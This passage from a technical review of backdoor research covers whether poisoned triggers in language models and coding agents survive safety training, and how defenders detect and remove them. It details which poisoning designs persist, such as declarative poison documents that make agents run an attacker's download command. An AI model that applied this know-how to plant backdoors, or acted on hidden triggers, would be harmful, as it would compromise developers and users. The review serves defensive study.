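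The difference in behaviour between prompts with and without the trigger shows that the bad behaviour depends on the trigger, but it doesn't explain why size and reasoning helped the backdoor survive. A larger model may give the target a larger margin, but it may also need smaller changes to its weights to learn the safety data. Training with reasoning changes the text the model learns from, and may also change how firmly the model links the trigger to the target. So *Sleeper Agents* shows that a trigger-dependent behaviour can survive safety training, but it doesn't compare strong and weak dependency.

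Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. An attacker who can only put pages on the web can't fine-tune the model, and any backdoor they plant has to survive more stages of training. Later studies therefore poisoned the pretraining data.

### Some pretraining backdoors survive and others don't

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in each run. After this, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, then preference training on the same data.

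One backdoor made the poisoned models produce gibberish, and after all the later training it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. A response counted as gibberish if, roughly speaking, another language model gave its tokens an average probability below 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models. This backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

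Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could let an attacker steal private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten request did from unpoisoned models. This comparison doesn't isolate the trigger's effect, because both the model and the request differ.

The third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did not measurably survive. With the trigger present, poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. However, the trigger still often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent.

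Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the models were poisoned during pretraining, before they had learned to refuse. As Souly and colleagues point out, a model at that stage would be expected to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. The trigger therefore adds little to the prediction, so training does little to make the model rely on it. When safety training later teaches the model to refuse, it may depend on the trigger too weakly for the backdoor to survive. Gibberish is different, because almost nothing in ordinary text except the trigger predicts it.

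This explanation fits the idea that dependency helps a backdoor survive, but the experiment does not test it. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of their attacks until the models had learned to hold conversations, so they called a backdoor persistent if a fully trained poisoned model behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one. This comparison shows what remained at the end of training, but it does not show how much of the backdoor the later training had removed.

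### Stating a rule worked better than showing it

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends this approach to agents, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. Clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The target was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

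The paper compares two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a fake conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking document, such as a forum answer or a change log, that states that the trigger calls for the command.

There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string placed in text that the agent reads during an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent gave the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

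| Trigger | Declarations, 0.6 billion | Declarations, 1.7 billion | Declarations, 4 billion | Demonstrations, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who will get many chances, but it gives much higher numbers than a single try. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each try, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

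$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

A result of 92.7% then corresponds to a $p$ of about 8%, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. But prompts vary, and repeated successes on an easy prompt count only once, so the true average for a single try may be higher than these figures but can't be lower. Most ASRs reported for other agents come from a single try, so they are not directly comparable.

For the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The ASR was low before supervised fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. Clean training taught it that format, which allowed the trigger to work. Dividing the final ASR by the ASR after pretraining would therefore give a persistence far above 100%, but that figure would mostly reflect the model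 learning the format rather than how well the backdoor survived.

The same problem makes it hard to tell why the demonstrations failed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that a declaration gives the model a general belief about what to do when the trigger appears, while a demonstration teaches it a pattern of response that clean conversations easily overwrite. But the fake conversations used 32 formats, none of them the agent's own, so the demonstrated behaviour may never have carried over to the agent's format, leaving clean training nothing to overwrite. The declarations were also more varied, with 50 styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations.

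The agents passed the main checks for dependency on the trigger. Unpoisoned models never gave the command, even on triggered prompts. The poisoned models never gave it on a standard set of clean requests, and gave it on at most 0.06% of tries when tasks that normally contained the rare string lacked it. At that rate, at most about 2% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, so the string accounts for most of the 10.5%.

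The file-path trigger, which produced the headline result, had a looser control. Its clean requests were different tasks rather than the same requests with another company's name in the path. They show that the agent doesn't run the command on every request, but they don't show exactly which feature of the triggered requests it responds to. The name probably matters more than any particular path, since the rate after supervised fine-tuning was almost the same for paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%) and new ones (92.0%).

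The results for the rare string also varied a lot between training runs. The 10.5% is an average of three runs, one of which reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%. The backdoors differed at least threefold even though they were made from the same kind of poison and nobody deliberately gave the models different levels of dependency.

Attack success rises more consistently with model size. All three models saw the same amount of text and poison, and the attack succeeded more often in the larger ones with either trigger. *Sleeper Agents* found the same trend, while Zhang and colleagues saw a clear benefit of size only for the prompt-repeating backdoor. A larger model may learn a rare rule more firmly or lose less of it later, and the final rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

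### Clean training can also wear a backdoor away

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor models of very different sizes. This is sometimes taken to mean that such backdoors also last, but they did not test persistence on the models they trained from scratch. In the other models where they did test it, the backdoors generally faded.

In one experiment, researchers took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Once the attack success rate had reached almost 100%, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate fell slowly.

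Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing the poison into the training data, which varied in how often a batch of training examples contained poison and how much it contained. All three gave an ASR of almost 100% at the start, but how fast it fell depended on the mixture. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They conclude that persistence may not be a single property that one number can describe.

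Differences in margins could produce this crossing. Suppose one backdoor has a margin of 10 on every input, and another has a margin of 4 on half the inputs and 14 on the rest. Both start with an ASR of about 100%. After clean training lowers every margin by 6, the first backdoor works on almost all inputs and the second on about half. After a total drop of 12, the first mostly fails, while the second still works on about half. The average margin would not predict which backdoor survives better, because that depends on how much clean training follows. Souly and colleagues did not measure margins, so this is only a possible explanation.

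They measured how selective the backdoors were by testing the models without any trigger and with a phrase that resembled it. In a related test, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining. The poisoned model sometimes switched to German after the similar phrase too. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so the backdoor became more selective as it weakened. A low false triggering rate therefore doesn't mean that a backdoor is well protected from clean training.

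In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger was present. When they put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, the ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones the model had seen. When they mixed the poisoned examples evenly through the dataset, increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the ASR.

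### Training against the target behaviour

The clean examples in that experiment were ordinary instructions and answers. Safety training is more targeted, because it discourages the behaviour that an attacker may want. Souly and colleagues imitated this by training the models with German backdoors to answer German questions in English. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they made German answers less likely.

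For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the ASR to almost zero in 250 steps, even at a low learning rate of 0.00001. The result was the same whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 other examples. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 examples brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero.

This may be why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived and their harmful-request backdoor did not. Safety data contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, which train the model directly against compliance. But no examples correct a gibberish answer, and a model that never writes gibberish on clean prompts makes no such error for training to reduce. The same data could therefore train against one backdoor much more than another, even if the model relies equally strongly on both triggers.

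It also limits what one can infer from *Sleeper Agents*. The models in that paper kept their backdoors through training meant to remove harmful behaviour, whereas these German backdoors faded quickly. But the two studies used different models, ways of planting the backdoors and targets. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues used larger models with hidden reasoning, and that OpenAI's service may have changed only a small number of weights in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

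### Agents built on a compromised model

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers several points at which an attacker could enter an agent's supply chain, including shared datasets, crowdsourced fine-tuning and the pretrained model. In the last case, the developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The experiments used τ-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers, and WebArena, where it operates websites. According to the summary by Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks made the agents better at their ordinary work but left the attack success rate (ASR) essentially unchanged.

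This result agrees with those for the coding agents described earlier, where supervised fine-tuning caused most of the backdoor's weakening and reinforcement learning changed little, and for the command-line agents poisoned in pretraining. Three separate studies suggest that a developer can't rely on this kind of reinforcement learning to remove an inherited backdoor.

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning barely changed even the backdoors that already rarely worked, so surviving it is not a sign of a strong link between trigger and target.

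### The same backdoor at three learning rates

As with image models, the learning rate alone can determine whether a backdoor survives. The clearest example is *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the April 2026 study of models that reason in internal vectors. The attacker trains the embedding of one trigger token to steer the model's hidden reasoning towards a wrong answer. The study tested persistence in a version built on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters.

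The developer then fine-tuned the model for 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples. The table shows the ASR afterwards for nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.01 | Weight decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Researchers who tested only the first two rates would conclude that fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor, but if they tested only the highest rate with strong weight decay, they would conclude that fine-tuning removes it completely. Accuracy on clean inputs was at least 99% in all nine cases, so the developer would have had no reason to prefer the gentler settings.

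At the highest learning rate, the results for weight decay are odd. ASR was 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a little, and zero with more. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, too many for the choice of inputs to explain the gap between 33% and 69%. But the paper gives only one result for each setting, and training runs can differ by chance. The finding about learning rates is therefore much more reliable than any conclusion about how much weight decay to use.

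The combination probably removed the backdoor mainly by changing how the rest of the network responds to the trigger, rather than by directly shrinking the trigger's embedding. At 32 examples per step, the batch size used to plant the backdoor, 25 passes take about 7,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight changed only by weight decay would shrink by at most 7% over those steps.

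Of the questions the model answers correctly without the trigger, the ASR in the paper's main results is the share that change to the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. It shows whether the model depends on the trigger for each input, but not how strongly. Such a measure can miss effects that don't change the answer. In a separate test of a partly trained backdoor, the trigger disturbed the model's internal reasoning on all 200 inputs, but 74 answers were still correct.

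Learning rates from different studies are hard to compare because full and low-rank fine-tuning respond differently to the same rate. The content of the fine-tuning data can also matter more than the learning rate. Souly and colleagues used the lowest rate in the table, 0.00001, and still removed their German backdoor, because their examples trained the model directly against it. A report that a backdoor "survived clean fine-tuning" therefore means little without the settings and the data.

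### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that a model's owner plants for useful purposes, so persistence is a benefit. The triggers are in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. One trigger switches on a stricter safety mode, and others change the style of the answers, unlock restricted answers or make the model identify its owner.

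They planted each of the four backdoors separately in each of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using low-rank fine-tuning on only 200 triggered and 200 clean examples. The trigger worked every time in 14 of the 16 combinations, and 94% and 82% of the time in the other two, both on Gemma-2-9B. Without the trigger, the backdoor behaviour appeared on at most 4% of inputs.

Next, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either general instructions or programming. The general instructions resembled the data used to plant the backdoors, and most of the behaviours survived. The programming data was less similar and weakened some of them. The safety behaviour was especially sensitive in some models. When a backdoor weakened, the model usually stopped responding to the trigger rather than behaving erratically.

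P-Trojan and several image backdoors showed the same pattern, which fits sharing better than isolation. But the two datasets may have changed the models by different amounts, which could also produce this pattern.

Training on similar data can also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' German questions concerned the same behaviour as the backdoor, and training on them removed it. Data may help a backdoor survive when it exercises the same skills and weaken it when it calls for the opposite response. Li and colleagues report that their backdoors survive less well if the new data includes strong or competing system instructions, which occupy the same place in the prompt as the trigger.

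They measured the behaviour with and without the trigger before the later fine-tuning, but their persistence results give only the rate with it, so we can't tell how selective the behaviour still was. Nearly all of the backdoors started at 100%, so the starting rates can't explain why some lasted longer than others.

### A trigger with a volume control

Most of these studies treat the trigger as either present or absent. Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built a backdoor whose effect grows with the number of times the trigger appears. The backdoor makes the model reason at unnecessary length, which wastes the operator's computing power. The answers remain at least about as accurate, so ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the attack.

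The experiments covered five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote an average of 135 tokens without the trigger, 315 with one copy of it and 458 with two. A version fine-tuned only on clean data wrote between 129 and 150 tokens in all three cases. This is unusually good evidence that the model's behavior depends on the trigger, because it compares the same model with zero, one and two copies of the trigger and includes a clean model for comparison.

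The test of persistence is much weaker. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 new clean examples, with the same settings they had used to plant the backdoor. The models' reasoning still grew longer with each added copy of the trigger. But the researchers had used 300 examples to plant the backdoor, 200 of them poisoned. The models also reasoned at a normal length when the trigger was absent, so the clean examples gave them little to correct. A few thousand varied examples might have had a very different effect.

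With the graded trigger, two copies have a stronger effect than one, but they act on the same model. This result therefore doesn't show whether stronger reliance on a trigger helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning either. Testing that would require comparing models that respond more and less strongly to the same trigger.

### Did the studies measure dependency?

The next table lists the experiments. The last column compares behaviour with and without the trigger in each one.

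| Study | Models | Later training | What remained | Evidence that the trigger was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Claude models of several sizes | Supervised, adversarial and reinforcement learning | Backdoors survived, best in the largest models | Prompts with and without the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts; no measurable rise in harmful answers | Same models without the trigger, for gibberish |
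| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.6 to 4 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Up to 92.7% in 32 tries | Unpoisoned models; matched prompts for the rare string |
| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor | 6.9 billion | Clean pretraining, or training against German answers | Slow decline, or almost 0% | Inputs with no trigger or a similar phrase |
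| Souly and colleagues, harmful requests | 8 billion | 100,000 clean examples | Almost 0% | Inputs with no trigger or a similar phrase, when the poison was mixed in evenly |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Customer-service and web agents | Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | ASR essentially unchanged by reinforcement learning | An unchanged ASR cannot show this by itself |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | 0.124 billion | 25 passes over clean data | 99% to 100% at low learning rates, 0% to 69% at a higher one | Same questions with and without the trigger |
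| Li and colleagues | 7 to 13 billion | General instructions or programming | Mostly kept, or sometimes weakened | Comparison before the later training only |
| Yi and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | 100 clean examples | Reasoning still grew with the trigger | None, one or two copies of the trigger |

Most of these studies can show that a model depended on its trigger at some point, but only Zhan and colleagues, working with a coding agent, deliberately varied how strongly it did. Model size, the wording of the poison, the learning rate and the clean data all affected survival, and in comparisons across papers any of them could hide an effect of dependency or be mistaken for one.

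Some of the models needed for a better test may already exist. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The prompt-repeating backdoor would be the easiest to study because its target is an exact text. Researchers could calculate how much the trigger raises the probability of that text after pretraining, then check whether the models with the largest increase leaked the most after safety training.

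## Does strong dependency make a backdoor easier to find and remove?

If a trigger can make a model give the target label on almost any input, something in the model must be able to override the rest of the input. This can leave traces that a defender can look for without knowing the trigger. The poisoned training examples reinforce one another, a small change to the input can force the target label, and a small change to the weights may force it without the trigger. A large margin could therefore help a backdoor survive fine-tuning but also make it easier to find.

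Many of the results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model (or poisoned example) higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a defender who has to pick one can still get many false alarms even when the AUROC is high.

### Finding the examples behind the strongest feature

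Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defence can't tell a trigger from an ordinary feature using the data alone. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats, and the hats then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat", although every poisoned image was plausible and correctly labelled. A defence therefore has to assume something about the backdoor. Theirs assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that one more example of it changes the model's output more than one more example of any equally common feature.

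To search all features at once, they estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other. They train many models on random subsets $S'$ of the data and fit a set of weights for each example $z$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

Here $f(z; S')$ is the margin on $z$ after training on $S'$, and $w_{z,i}$ is the amount that example $i$ adds to it. Poisoned examples should raise one another's margins, because each one teaches the model to use the trigger. The algorithm looks for the set $P$ of $p$ examples, out of $n$, that maximises

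$$\sum_{z \in P} \left( \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in P} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin P} w_{z,i} \right)$$

This compares the average effect of examples inside the set with the average effect of those outside it.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best set contains exactly the poisoned examples if

$$\delta > 2\,p\,C \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; n^{1/4}$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger's lead in strength over the next feature, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the right-hand side is about $22{,}000\,C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the approximation would have to be extremely accurate unless $C$ is tiny. The defender would also need to know $p$, and finding the best set exactly takes too long. In practice, they try several sizes, start from random sets and swap examples in and out for as long as the total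 improves. Examples that keep ending up in the final sets get high scores.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, these scores had an AUROC between 74% and 96%. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one test) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Many of the removed images were clean. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been.

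A rival defence, ISPL, assumes instead that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. It did slightly better in six of the tests, on both clean and triggered images. It did worse in the two where the poisoned images had correct labels and were unaltered apart from the trigger. Its accuracy on triggered images in those tests was 82% and 71%, compared with about 84% and 85% for the other defence. Such images help the model learn the class, so they violate ISPL's assumption.

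A well-established backdoor can be harder to detect by measuring its strength. In the test where the trigger's strength had levelled off, detection based on estimated strength had an AUROC of only 61%. Using smaller training subsets raised this to 99%. The method also requires the training data and, in these tests, 100,000 trained models for each attack, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it.

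### Reconstructing a trigger

With a finished model, a defender can search for a small change that forces many different inputs to the same label. Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, give the usual objective for images:

$$\min_{M,\,\Delta} \sum_x \ell\big(t,\; f((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda \|M\|_1$$

The mask $M$ selects pixels, and $\Delta$ gives their new values. The first term is small when the model assigns label $t$ to the changed images, and the second penalises changing many pixels. The defender repeats the search for each label. Neural Cleanse, a widely used version, flags the model if the change found for one label is much smaller than those for the rest.

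Zhu and colleagues tested whether backdoors that tolerate variation in their triggers are easier to detect. For ten attacks on CIFAR-10, they measured the smallest change to the trigger that stopped it from working. Neural Cleanse generally detected the more tolerant attacks more easily, and tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in its AUROC. This makes sense because the search only has to find something close to the trigger. A larger margin should make a trigger more tolerant, but they did not measure margins, and ten attacks are a small sample.

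Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, consider a developer who can run a model but can't inspect its weights. Their search makes random changes to a candidate trigger and usually keeps only the improvements. An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) would not register an improvement too small to change any label, so they use a smoothed version over $b$ test images:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_x \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,\delta(x)}}$$

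Here $\delta(x)$ is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label, and $\gamma$ sets how closely the score follows the ordinary ASR.

On a public collection of clean and backdoored models, *DeBackdoor* had an AUROC of 100% for triggers blended into the whole image. For patch triggers, it had 100% on three of the four datasets and 90% on handwritten digits. Some of the digit patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. A patch that large can redraw the digit, so the search could find effective triggers for clean models too. Whenever it misidentified the target of a backdoored digit classifier, its answer was 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

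It also detected two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the smoothed ASR averaged 29% to 48% on clean models and 98% to 100% on backdoored ones. For LIRA, which adds faint noise, it averaged 10% to 16% on clean models and 59% to 99% on backdoored ones. The AUROC was 100% for both attacks. But on CIFAR-10, the smoothed ASR of the LIRA models averaged at most 75%, so the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for WaNet would miss at least a fifth of them.

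### Perturbing the weights

A text trigger is harder to reconstruct when it is a style, because no particular words appear in every triggered text. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore search for a change to the model's weights instead. They reason that the units behind a backdoor are usually inactive on clean text, but that a small change to the weights can activate them. Those units can override the others, so a change that pushes a few texts to the target should push most other texts there too.

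CLIBE collects texts that the model confidently gives one label. It then adjusts the weights in one attention layer, within a fixed limit, until a few of those texts get a different label. For the remaining texts, it measures how far the new label's score exceeds the highest of the others. CLIBE flags the model if these differences are tightly clustered, as shown by low entropy. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored toxicity classifier and 2.89 for a clean one.

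In slides for a conference talk, Zeng and colleagues (2025) outline a theorem about a simple two-layer classifier. Under the theorem, a small weight change can make a backdoored classifier firmly assign nearly all inputs from the other class to the target class, but no change of the same relative size can do this to a clean classifier. The theorem assumes that training has found the best possible weights for both classifiers, which may not happen in practice.

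The next table gives detection rates for a news classifier whose trigger worked on only one class of text. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct trigger words. Each method falsely flagged between 7.5% and 10% of clean models.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text continued by a language model | 75% | 21% | 38% |
| Writing style | 96% | 13% | 67% |
| Sentence structure | 58% | 54% | 50% |

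Zeng and colleagues chose the thresholds for PICCOLO and DBS that produced the best results, which gave both methods an advantage in the comparison. When the trigger worked on every class, CLIBE detected 85% to 98% of backdoors of the same three types, again with a false alarm rate of 7.5%.

Weaker backdoors were somewhat harder to detect. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 85%, and CLIBE's detection rate fell from at least 90% to 80%. They trained only 20 models at each rate, so the drop in detection may amount to two or three models.

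They also scanned 49 popular models from the Hugging Face repository and flagged one as probably backdoored. A false alarm rate of 2% would produce about one flag among 49 clean models, so the flag is weak evidence by itself. They sent Hugging Face further evidence of the model's behaviour. CLIBE can also detect language models altered to write toxic text, but according to the slides, it is hard to extend to backdoors that always produce one fixed text. A backdoor that makes a coding agent issue a specific harmful command would be of this kind.

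### Comparing a model's internal activity and weights

Another approach is to look for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this at several points while a language model was learning a backdoor. It reports that with a simple trigger, every detector had an AUROC above 94% once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of the activity-based detectors did little better than guessing, although the backdoor worked reliably. A reliable backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily produce activity that looks unusual to a given detector.

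These detectors need a triggered input, which a developer may never find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the suspect model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. An obsessive interest in a fictional series triggered its backdoor, and only one text was related to this trigger. A comparison of the model's internal activity with that of a matched reference model ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers or arithmetic. The text would not have activated the backdoor, but it would have shown an investigator what subject to try next.

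Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. It compares each token's score with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models, because clean fine-tuning also changes the response to some tokens more than others. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

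The method's results depend on how the clean models were trained. With a different training recipe, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models as backdoored. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. Larger models may also be harder to check. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned low-rank corrections in which the AUROC fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

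Finding a trigger this way doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the ASR was still 97%, so the backdoor did not depend on the weight changes that had revealed the trigger.

Some attacks narrow or disguise the dependency so that these traces weaken while the backdoor still works.

### Reconstructing the change inside the model

A defender who can estimate what a trigger does inside a model can train the model to resist it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work with the features $F(x)$ that an image classifier's last layer receives. For each class $k$, they find the smallest shift $s$ that would move every clean image into that class:

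$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(F(x_i) + s) \ge 0$$

for every other class $j$ and every clean image $x_i$, where $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Poisoned training tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the other images, so the target should need an unusually small shift. That shift also resembles the average change the real trigger makes to the features.

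Iwahana and colleagues standardise the sizes of the shifts and flag any class whose score falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 across six attacks, and the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean model's lowest score was −2.45, so the CIFAR-10 threshold of −2 would have produced a false alarm; they used −3.5 there. The lowest score tends to be lower with 200 classes than with ten, but they report only one clean model for each dataset, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

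They then fine-tune the model on clean images, using 5% of the training data, to minimise

$$\ell\big(g(F(x)),\, y\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(g(F(x) + s),\, y\big)$$

where $g$ is the last layer and $y$ is the correct label. The second term teaches the model to give the right answer even after the shift. Ordinary clean fine-tuning has no such term.

The table compares average results across the six attacks, all with 10% of the training data poisoned. FT-SAM and SAU are other modified forms of fine-tuning.

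| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.4% | 39.9% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Reconstructed shift | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

The new method was the only one to keep the average ASR below 3% on both datasets while losing less than two points of accuracy on each. It was not the best on every measure, and it still left an ASR of 10.9% for *BadNets* on CIFAR-10. Feature shift tuning did much worse here than in its developers' tests, perhaps because the training settings and the attacks differed.

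### Other inputs can still reach the target

A low ASR shows that the known trigger no longer works, but other inputs may still activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with two defences, BAN and NAD. After BAN, the original triggers' ASR fell to between 9% and 21%, but other small changes to the images still made the model predict the target class 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers' ASR fell to between 8% and 10%, while other changes still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

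They explain this by the average change that a trigger makes to the features:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of the features over a set of images. To test the role of this direction in a backdoored model, they moved the features of clean images along $d$ without changing the images. The target's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% after all of it.

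In this account, a backdoor works in two steps. The trigger shifts the model's features, and the last layer responds to the shifted features by choosing the target. A defence can stop the known trigger from shifting the features but leave the last layer's response intact, so any other input that causes a similar shift still gives the target. The model would then rely mainly on a direction in its features rather than on one pattern of pixels. This may be why Popovic and colleagues could find a single trigger that worked on many images even when the attacker had trained the model with a different trigger for each one.

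Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make even a clean classifier give a chosen label. Abad and colleagues show that the original triggers do nothing to clean models, but they don't report how often the changes they computed work on those models. Some of the 63% to 87% may therefore come from this ordinary vulnerability rather than the backdoor. They also computed each change for one image and one model, which makes these changes less convenient for an attacker than a reusable sticker.

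The target is also an ordinary class, and real members of that class may shift the features in a similar direction, so a defender who deletes the direction risks reducing accuracy. The method of Iwahana and colleagues acts on the second link by training the last layers to tolerate the shift, so it would be worth testing with other inputs and a clean model for comparison.

Language models, too, may respond to more than one trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also bring out harmful answers in backdoored models. Moving the trigger to a different place in the prompt made little difference.

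### Models can relearn a backdoor quickly

Even when the trigger fails, the model may keep most of what it needs to respond to the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) retrained image models that had passed removal tests, using five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which were poisoned. The ASR returned to an average of about 82% in models treated with a leading pruning defence and 85% in those treated with feature shift tuning. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor. This agrees with the faster relearning seen earlier in a *BadNets* model after super-fine-tuning.

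For comparison, they fine-tuned backdoored models on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger. After this "exact purification", trying to restore the backdoor raised the average ASR for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Most defenders can't use this method because they don't know the trigger.

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation along the straight line between the backdoored model $\theta_0$ and the repaired one $\theta_1$:

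$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1$$

At $t = 1$, the backdoor doesn't work. For most defences, the ASR rose above 20% before the mixture was half backdoored model. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less up to the halfway point and began to rise only when the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model. Most defences had moved the model just far enough from the backdoored one for the trigger to fail, so a little training on poisoned data could restore the backdoor.

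Their own defence, PAM, tries to move the model further. At each step it computes the gradient not at the current parameters $\theta$ but at a point nearer to the backdoored model:

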